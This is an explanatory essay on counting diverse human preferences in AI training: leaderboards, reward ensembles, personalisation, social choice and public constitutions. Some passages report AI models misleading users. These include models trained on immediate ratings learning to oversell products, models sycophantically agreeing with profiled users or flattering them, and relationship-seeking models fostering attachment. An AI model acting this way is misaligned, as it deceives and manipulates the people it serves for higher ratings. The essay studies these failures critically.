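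The failures look less serious once the missing model is identified. At a dispersion of 0.1, it was almost certainly the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first in two categories that supplied 30% of the simulated users but sixth in the Bradley–Terry ranking. The second choice was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro in one of those categories and GPT-4o in the other, and these were the top two models in the Bradley–Terry ranking. So most of the users whom the list supposedly failed could find their second choice on it, and for many that was the finished version of their first choice. Local stability ignores how strongly users prefer an excluded model, so it treats a slight preference the same as the strong dissatisfaction of the 40% in the divided population.

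The simulation also assumes that each user has one fixed ranking of models, whatever they ask. Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences depend on the request and on chance variation in the models' answers. Nobody has yet tried the method on real voters.

### How many models are enough?

Some populations have no locally stable shortlist. *MILP the Gap* (2026) restates a known result that, in some electorates, every shortlist of k options leaves out one that nearly 2/(k + 1) of voters prefer to everything on the list. For a shortlist of three, that is nearly half the voters.

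There is better news in the other direction. Song, Nguyen and Lin proved in *A few good choices* (2025) that five options are always enough to keep the share below half, however many options there are and however voters rank them. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a simplified proof. It begins by picking a number t between 0 and 1 and constructing a lottery over the options. The lottery has a special property: for any option, at most 1 − t of voters prefer it to more than a fraction t of the lottery. Next, draw k options from the lottery as the shortlist. For each voter, with probability at least 1 − t^k, the shortlist is good enough that anything the voter likes better must beat more than a fraction t of the lottery. A voter who prefers some outsider to the whole shortlist is therefore either one of the unlucky t^k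 or one of the 1 − t who rank that outsider very high. Some shortlist must then satisfy

share who prefer any one outsider ≤ 1 − t + t^k

For k = 5, the best choice of t is about 0.67, and the share comes to 46.5%.

| Places on the shortlist | Limit for local stability | Some electorates force nearly | A suitable shortlist always keeps it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 62% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 47% |
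| 10 | 10% | 18% | 30% |

For long lists, Charikar and colleagues report a bound of 4.91/k, well below the leaderboard method's 16/k. But the proofs assume complete rankings from every voter, which no leaderboard has. In practice, the worst cases may be rare. *MILP the Gap* shows by computer that three options are always enough for a majority when there are at most eight to choose from.

### A separate ranking for each request

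The groups in the Arena simulation were kinds of request, so someone who asks for both code and poems belongs to two of them and might do best with a different model for each.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model to rank AI models for any given request. They replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 AI models. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict which model would win a vote on that request.

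This saves many votes. Requests about SQL, a database query language, make up 0.6% of requests on Arena. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such requests, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total. In tests on two broad categories, mathematics and Chinese, the trained model produced a ranking close to the best achievable when given 100 to 250 example requests, without any new votes on them.

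The researchers also built routers, which send each request to the model with the highest predicted score, and entered them on Arena in January 2025. The best router, which chose among 34 models, scored 1,389, while the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, scored 1,364. A 25-point lead corresponds to about 54% of the vote. When Frick and colleagues compared scores in the worst category of request, the lead grew to 51 points, or about 57%. The router sent many mathematics questions to OpenAI's o1 and creative requests to Gemini, so part of its advantage came from avoiding each model's weaknesses.

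A router helps a minority only when its requests differ from everyone else's. If users split 60 to 40 over how to answer the same question about grief, the router still sends all of them to the model the majority prefers. Frick and colleagues also suggest personal leaderboards, which average the rankings over a user's past requests, but two people with the same history and opposite tastes would get the same leaderboard.

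### Small portfolios of rankings and models

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing Arena's global ranking with a handful of the 389 rankings they fitted to different groups of votes. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the model that won a high enough chance of winning. They built this portfolio by repeatedly adding the ranking that covered the most uncovered votes. With the required chance set at 65%, five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking.

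Chance alone could produce a similar number, so this doesn't prove that users fall into five camps. Suppose five rankings each confidently pick a winner for every pair of models by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one of them is right about a given vote is 1 − (1/2)^5, or 96.9%. The five chosen rankings came from votes in Thai, Dutch creative requests, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian questions about specialist knowledge, while more than half of Arena's votes come from much bigger groups. Rankings fitted to small samples tend to be overconfident, and overconfidence raises the score on this measure. A convincing test would assign each voter to one ranking and then use it to predict that voter's later votes, but the data didn't identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues had to treat every vote as a separate user.

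They also chose portfolios of models. Here a model covers a vote if it has an estimated 80% chance of being at least as good as the winner. The two portfolio columns show different methods of selection.

| Number of models | Portfolio chosen step by step | Portfolio chosen by integer programming | Top of the global ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5% | 16.2% | 10.6% |
| 6 | 61.1% | 39.3% | 20.9% |
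| 10 | 73.5% | 51.9% | 34.5% |

The six models chosen by integer programming cover almost twice as many votes as the global top six. But some of that advantage may come from the two columns evidently not measuring coverage in quite the same way. Both start with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, yet its coverage is 16.2% in one and 10.6% in the other. A varied set still plausibly serves more people than the top six, several of which are versions of the same Gemini model, but we can't tell from these numbers how many more.

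### Reward models that keep the disagreement

A developer can also preserve disagreement earlier, during training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small weighted ensemble of reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that favour the first answer equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, for example, the reward models that favour it should have 60% of the weight. The developer then trains a separate chatbot on each reward model.

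An ensemble doesn't have to be large. If a developer could copy the tastes of k randomly chosen people into k reward models, the average squared error between the ensemble and the public would be at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward models would keep the typical gap to 10 percentage points or less.

Since nobody can copy raters' tastes directly, Halpern and colleagues train the ensemble step by step. The first reward model learns from the actual split among raters instead of the majority label. Each later model learns from the remaining error, and training then readjusts all the weights. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, ensembles of two to four small reward models matched the splits better than any single model that always picks one side could. Gains tapered off at around six models.

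That is an easy standard to beat, because a reward model that always favors the majority's choice will be 40 points off on a 60–40 split. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can also estimate that 60% of people would prefer an answer. The ensemble's practical appeal is that it can be used to train a second chatbot for the other 40%, which the Bradley–Terry model can't.

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting chatbots. A company can show users several answers side by side or merge them into one. It can pick the chatbot that best fits a user's declared preference. Or it can draw a chatbot at random according to the weights, which has the drawbacks of any lottery over models.

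*Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes populations which show that calibration doesn't guarantee that the chatbots correspond to real groups. An ensemble of ten reward models that match the ten rankings in the mixed population is also perfectly calibrated to the divided population, because both populations produce the same votes. But all ten models rank F fourth, so none of the chatbots would give F as its top answer, and the 40% who love F would be no better off than before. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes can't reveal the hidden groups.

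They also show how to remove outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. This could keep dangerous views out of the ensemble, but it could equally remove a harmless minority. If 10% of people disagree with the rest about everything, a reward model that represents them disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for one that represents the majority, so the filter would flag the minority's model.

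### Menus of models

If a company offers several models, the simplest way to match them to people is to let people choose. In the earlier example, where model A writes dense English and model B writes plain English, average welfare rises from 0.62 with the best single model to 0.69 if everyone picks the model that suits them.

Most people may never open the menu, however. Suppose only one in five of those who would gain from switching does so:

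| What the company offers | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| Only A | 0.45 |
| Only B | 0.62 |
| Both, with A as the default | 0.50 |
| Both, with B as the default | 0.63 |
| Both, and everyone chooses well | 0.69 |

The choice of default model matters far more than whether users have a menu of models, so a company that offers a menu still needs to choose the default carefully.

A developer that offers several models also has to decide which ones to include. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer has listed the qualities that matter, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, and has a reward model for each. Users differ only in how much weight they give each quality. The paper's algorithm, PALM, looks for a small set of models that includes a nearly ideal one for every possible set of weights. It lays out a grid of weights, trains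 a new model only where it can't show that an existing one is good enough, and then removes models that the others make redundant.

The proved limit on the size of the menu is

number of models ≤ d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

where d is the number of qualities, and μ and α set how much loss the developer will tolerate. With μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, which are loose tolerances, the limit is 96 models for two qualities and about 6,900 for three. PALM trains far fewer models than its grid contains, and its menus generally came closer to users' ideal models than menus of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. But the formula shows how quickly a menu could grow if a company tried to cover every quality that users care about.

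With a menu of models, users can try a few presets, which is easier than putting numbers on their values. Kim and colleagues note that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may dislike the model that those exact weights produce. A menu can't help a user who wants something that isn't on the developer's list of qualities, such as a religious outlook. A menu covering every possible set of weights would also include a model that gives harmlessness no weight, so a company would have to rule out part of the range before building the menu.

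### A model for each user

Personalisation goes further by fitting the model to each person. *PerSPL* (2026) groups personalised reward models into three approaches: giving the model a description of the user as an extra input, adding a small set of parameters for each user to a shared model, and training a shared model to adapt quickly from a few examples.

Gârbacea, who argues that personalisation should replace aggregation, reports that personalised models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. The computing required looks manageable, since S-LoRA, a system Gârbacea cites, can serve thousands of sets of personal parameters from a single graphics processor.

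A more serious obstacle is the lack of data on each user. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested how well a personalised reward model predicts Arena users' choices after seeing a few of their earlier choices. Its accuracy was 59.8% after one comparison, 64.6% after two, 72.7% after three and 72.5% after four. Three comparisons per person is a small number, but most people rate almost nothing. The developers using a coding assistant rated 0.6% of their turns. At that rate, a user would need about 500 turns to provide three ratings, and those would be thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, which carry less information than comparisons.

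Personalisation can make a model less accurate when there is too little data on each user. In *Aplaud* (2026), accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.3% on one dataset and from 79.4% to 69.1% on another when the researchers kept only a tenth of each user's data. A model without personalisation did better on both datasets. A company can avoid this by giving new users the shared model until it has enough data on them. Occasional users might then keep the shared model indefinitely, while the heavy users whose ratings already dominate the average would also get their own models.

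### Echoes and limits

A personal reward model also removes a safeguard, because people who don't share a user's mistake can no longer outvote it. Models already agree with users inappropriately more often when they have a profile of them. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because a few shared viewpoints are less likely to create an echo chamber than a separate model for each person.

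Gârbacea takes this objection seriously and adds others. A model that knows someone's values and weaknesses could manipulate them, or gradually shift their preferences towards whatever suits the company. It could infer a user's health or politics from apparently harmless choices. It could also satisfy people's current preferences so well that it removes the friction that leads them to change their minds. Gârbacea replies that a shared model narrows opinion too, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays staying neutral on a contested question. This is a good argument against assuming that one model for everybody is neutral, but it doesn't show that a personal model would do less harm. Which effect is more serious could easily vary by subject.

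Gârbacea proposes to personalise some things and not others:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt only with safeguards | Value-laden topics, emotionally charged conversations, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, protection of third parties |

Much of the disagreement among raters concerns length, detail and format, so varying only what the first row of the table covers would satisfy many people who are now disappointed by a single default, at little risk. The boundaries between the rows are less clear than the table suggests. A user who asks for an encouraging tone may get an answer in which every sentence is true but the main objection to a plan is missing. Companies would therefore have to test each model with many different user profiles, and each extra model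 they offer would need its own safety tests. A fault that affects only one small group's version is also harder for outsiders to notice.

Even if every user had a perfectly personalised assistant, someone would still have to decide what counts as accurate, which topics need safeguards and which harms to third parties no user may request. These decisions would apply to everyone, including users who disagree with them.

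## Should users' immediate ratings decide at all?

Companies could also hold a vote on the rules that apply to every user. Researchers who agree that today's counts of user preferences are flawed disagree about how much such a vote should decide.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want to keep counting people's preferences, but openly and with better rules. They would start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone an AI system affects, rather than just its users. A tenant who receives an eviction letter would then count, as would the landlord who asked an assistant to write it. A developer who can't ask all the stakeholders could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people choose representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them.

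In the simplest version of the proposal, jurors each rank the same set of answers, a voting rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another version, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then use it to simulate ratings from a representative population and combine them. Either way, the developer has to choose the voting rule deliberately, whereas in ordinary RLHF the rule is a by-product of how the reward model fits the data.

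Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. Borda's rule elects C. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, elects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, elects B. Some rules also remove the incentive to lie. Suppose three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the developer takes the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, it stays at 6 whatever that person reports.

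*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, however fairly a developer counts them. When a developer asks raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, the raters judge how well each answer meets a standard, rather than report what they want for themselves. The developer should therefore aim for the standard and treat the ratings as evidence about it.

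Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Even if the survey measures their enjoyment accurately, it doesn't settle whether the model should produce those stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto. For harmful content, they would consider giving more say to the people most exposed to the harm, partly because those people tend to know more about it. If most raters don't recognize an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will teach the model that the trope is harmless.

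Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on the system's role. In their view, a good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, leaves hard personal choices to the user, respects the user's deeper values as well as the immediate request, and refuses to harm others. They want everyone with a stake to negotiate these standards, but they accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people can readily say how much cost or time matters to them. People's preferences also change over time, while the training data remain what *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls a "static snapshot".

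Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, ask how a company could justify an AI system to the people it affects. They criticize two popular goals, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, for giving too little guidance to a system that deals with many parties in many settings, and for giving people with other values no reason to accept the result. They would instead align AI with principles chosen through a fair process. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had already argued that the task is to find principles people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true morality.

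### Where the three positions conflict

When a user describes a quarrel with a friend or partner, gets a flattering reply and rates it highly, none of the three approaches treats that rating as decisive. Conitzer and colleagues would also want to hear from people in the friend's or partner's position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask whether a good adviser takes sides after hearing one version of events. One way to apply Gabriel and Keeling's idea is to look for a rule that both people could accept without knowing which of them will be talking to the assistant.

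Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a good objection to improving only how ratings are counted. If a company asks a perfectly representative jury which reply it likes better, the jury may well choose the flattering one too. Conitzer and colleagues partly answer this objection by suggesting that raters could explain their rankings by scoring each reply against a fixed list of principles. The system would learn to judge replies by each principle separately and then treat the principles as voters. Raters would then be answering a question close to the one that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to ask.

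But people also disagree about what a good assistant does. Some would want it to mention religion to a grieving user, and others would find that intrusive. Negotiators who disagree need a way to reach a decision, which is the subject of social choice theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and that groups can use different assistants when their choices barely affect anyone else.

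Where no real agreement exists, the proposal would allow developers to use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This is its weakest part, because a company that imagines what the public would accept may imagine the public agreeing with the company. Simulating the affected people with AI doesn't yet solve the problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that such simulations fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

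Gabriel and Keeling's position faces a similar difficulty, because people can disagree about which process is fair. A fair process can also produce a poor rule if the participants are badly informed. Still, losing a vote under a process you helped shape is different from learning that a company chose its model because other users clicked a button more often.

### Getting more from each rater

All three positions leave a use for ratings as evidence, and developers could learn more from each rater than a single vote reveals. As with Nash welfare, asking each person the same question twice can distinguish a population that is indifferent between A and B from one split evenly between two strongly opposed groups. If members of the opposed groups pick their favourite 99% of the time, the results are:

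| Result of two votes by the same person | Everyone indifferent | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 25% | 49% |
| B both times | 25% | 49% |
| One vote for each | 50% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that the second vote is independent of the first. A rater who remembers the first vote and wants to appear consistent will seem to have a strong preference. It also assumes that all raters are equally careful. A distracted rater who cares a lot may contradict themselves and look indifferent.

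The results that Halpern and colleagues review assume that people judge answers by the same known features and differ only in how much weight they give each one. They don't require developers to repeat the same question. One result assumes that people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, and another assumes that they always pick the answer they value more, in which case repeating a question would reveal nothing new. A different second question can help. Someone who prefers short answers could next choose between a short answer with a small mistake and a longer one without it, which would show how much accuracy they would give up for brevity.

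In a best-of-three choice, a rater picks a favourite from three answers. Such choices can distinguish the two populations described in the discussion of first choices, whose pairwise votes were all ties. When A, B and C are offered together, nobody in the first population picks B, while half of the second does. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that, under suitable conditions, these choices can reveal almost everything about how people's values for different answers vary together.

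The method relies on people judging two answers the same way whether or not a third is present. Shoppers often don't, because a product can look better next to a similar but clearly worse one. Near-clones could have the same effect on raters. Three long answers also take more effort to read than two.

Response times are cheaper to collect because the website can record them automatically. In a standard psychological model of choice, a person accumulates evidence until it favours one option by a set amount, and a larger difference in value gets them there sooner. For one person facing the same choice many times,

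strength of preference ∝ (share of choices for A − share of choices for B) / average decision time

If two people always pick A, one in two seconds and the other in four, the first person's preference is about twice as strong, a difference that votes alone can't show. But this comparison works only if both people need the same amount of evidence before choosing, and if the recorded time includes only deciding, not reading. In the earlier example, the users who were still learning English had the strongest preference of anyone, yet they could appear almost indifferent because they would read both answers slowly.

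Asking more questions is most practical with paid raters, because ordinary users rarely click thumbs up or thumbs down, and few would answer a second question. None of these methods can detect a mistaken preference, because a user can choose false reassurance quickly and consistently.

### What people think later

A developer could instead wait to ask for ratings until users can tell whether an answer helped them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks such as recommending products to shoppers. Models trained on ratings given straight after the conversation learned to make products sound better than they were, and their ratings rose while the shoppers' outcomes got worse. Other models were trained on ratings that simulated shoppers gave after seeing what would happen if they followed the advice. These models misled shoppers less. Real people who tried both kinds of model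 also achieved their goals more often with the one trained on later ratings, and were more satisfied with it.

Outcomes were easier to check in that experiment than in most conversations, because a shopper can see whether a product has the promised feature. The effects of personal advice are harder to trace. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025). Participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters said they had followed its advice, but their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had chatted with it about hobbies. A company that counted followed advice as a success would have overestimated the benefit to users.

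Return visits can mislead for a similar reason. Kirk, who led the PRISM project, and colleagues ran randomized trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed these models less but showed more signs of attachment and became keener to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. These results suggest that people may return more often even as their enjoyment declines.

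Later ratings can also mislead, because good advice can turn out badly through bad luck and a user may then blame the assistant. Many people also won't answer a follow-up survey. If 100,000 users try each version and 5% reply, chance alone typically moves the difference in approval by about one percentage point, compared with 0.22 points if everyone replies. A larger sample would reduce that error, but it wouldn't correct the bias if people who were harmed or had stopped using the product were less likely to reply.

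The best-measured parallel comes from social media. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm, which selected posts it predicted users would reply to, like or otherwise engage with. For each of 806 users, they collected the algorithm's top posts and the most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated posts from both sets without being told which was which. Because each user rated both sets, differences between users couldn't explain any difference in ratings between the sets.

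Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the most recent posts. For hostility towards the other political side, the figures were 46% and 38%. The algorithm's political posts made users feel worse about their opponents, and users didn't prefer them to the chronological ones. Users did slightly prefer the algorithm's choices when posts on all topics were counted, so engagement had some value as a measure of preference, but it was least accurate for the posts most likely to provoke people.

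Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, because people gave low ratings to posts from the other side. Asking people what they want therefore doesn't fully solve the problems of ranking by clicks. For chatbots, the Twitter result is a stronger warning about return rates and message counts than about thumbs-up ratings, which are already stated judgements. Users also rated the posts on the spot, so the experiment didn't measure regret or long-term wellbeing.

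When an early rating and a later one conflict, someone has to decide which counts. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that people always have a set of "true" values behind their inconsistent answers. They also warn that anyone with the power to correct raters' biases could use it to remove inconvenient feedback.

### Can staff overrule users without imposing their taste?

Expert testers and written rules give companies that power. OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec, and Anthropic's staff write the constitution, the document of principles it uses to train Claude. Conitzer and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of its first constitution, from 2022, as composed "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research. The case for a veto is still good. Testers can notice a fault that pleases users, as they did before OpenAI overruled them in April 2025, and a rule against deceiving people applies even when many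 users enjoy the deception.

Published rules restrain testers to some extent. If a tester objects that a model breaks a rule, outsiders can read the rule and argue about whether it applies, which they can't do when the tester says that the model feels wrong. But rules still leave a lot to judgment. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare raters who apply principles to judges who apply the law, and call raters' freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion". If a patient asks about a worrying symptom, one principle may favour full information and another may favour reducing the patient's anxiety. A rater has to decide which principle matters more before ranking the answers, and the recorded vote doesn't show how the rater made that decision.

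Buyl and colleagues studied this freedom in Anthropic's HH dataset and another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They conclude that current methods allow too much of it with too little scrutiny, and that a company can create a false impression of ethical compliance by publishing principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, notes that in a substantial share of preference data the principles either conflict or favour neither answer, so someone's judgement decides those cases. Razeghi also shows that an audit of a fixed set of answers can miss failures, because a deployed model may produce a different mix. Testers therefore need to examine the candidate model's own answers to realistic requests.

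People accept many decisions by experts they didn't elect, such as the public health officials and car designers that Schuster and Kilov (2025) discuss in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. They argue that such decisions are acceptable when the decision-makers are under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasonable justifications, which allow the people affected to contest the decision and seek a remedy. An AI company can publish its reasons without anyone's permission, but democratic oversight has to come from legislators and regulators.

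Some internal rules would also make it harder for staff to replace users' judgement with their own taste. A company could require every veto to cite a published rule and an example of the fault, and require managers who override a veto to record why. It could later check how often the objections proved right. If testers regularly objected to harmless changes in tone, managers would see this in the record and have a reason to give those objections less weight. A veto is also safer than letting staff choose any model they like, since it only keeps the old version in place. But testers who rejected one candidate after another could still steer the company towards the version they liked.

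### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, the best-known attempt to have people other than a company's staff write the principles for its AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

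They used Polis, a website that sorts participants into groups according to how they vote. It can then rank statements by a measure that rewards agreement between groups. Apart from a small correction for groups with few votes, the formula is

consensus on a statement = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree × …

Suppose 80% of participants are in one group and 20% in another. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small group accept a statement, it has 80% support overall. Another statement has 70% support in both groups. A simple vote ranks the first statement higher, but the consensus score multiplies the two groups' support rates, giving the first statement 0.19 and the second 0.49. Like Nash welfare, which also uses multiplication, this formula makes it hard for a majority to ignore a minority. It works here because Polis records which votes came from the same person.

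The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. It emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. As a result of the experiment, Anthropic added one principle, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024.

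Staff still made many choices. They wrote the first statements, removed some that participants submitted, merged duplicates and reworded the results as principles for training. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the whole population, but it would include only about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the public. All the participants were Americans, though not all of Claude's users are.

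In OpenAI's collective alignment survey, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible replies, rather than principles, for requests on which people's values differ, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared their choices with what its Model Spec implied and found that the two mostly agreed. It then used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec and adopted some of them, mainly clarifications. Participants were more willing than the company to let the model write political material tailored to a particular audience, but OpenAI declined that change because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It also held off on allowing erotica for adults, saying that it needed more research on how to offer it safely.

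When participants rank actual replies, they show how they would apply a principle as well as whether they like the sound of it. This avoids part of the problem that Buyl and colleagues describe. However, the method can only uncover disagreement about the requests and replies that the company chose to include.

Meta tried a slower method with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a forum whose results came out in 2024, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, discussed chatbots in small groups and put questions to experts. The organizers surveyed them before and after. Deliberation gives people time to consider arguments they would miss in a ten-second rating, although the organizers influence the outcome through the materials and experts they select. The forum didn't include training a model on the participants' opinions, so it can't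 show whether they would have liked such a model.

In all three exercises, the company kept the final decision. OpenAI published reasons for its refusals, so people who want tailored political material can see what they would have to rebut. Users who preferred the losing version in an A/B test get no such explanation, since most of them never learn that they were in a test.
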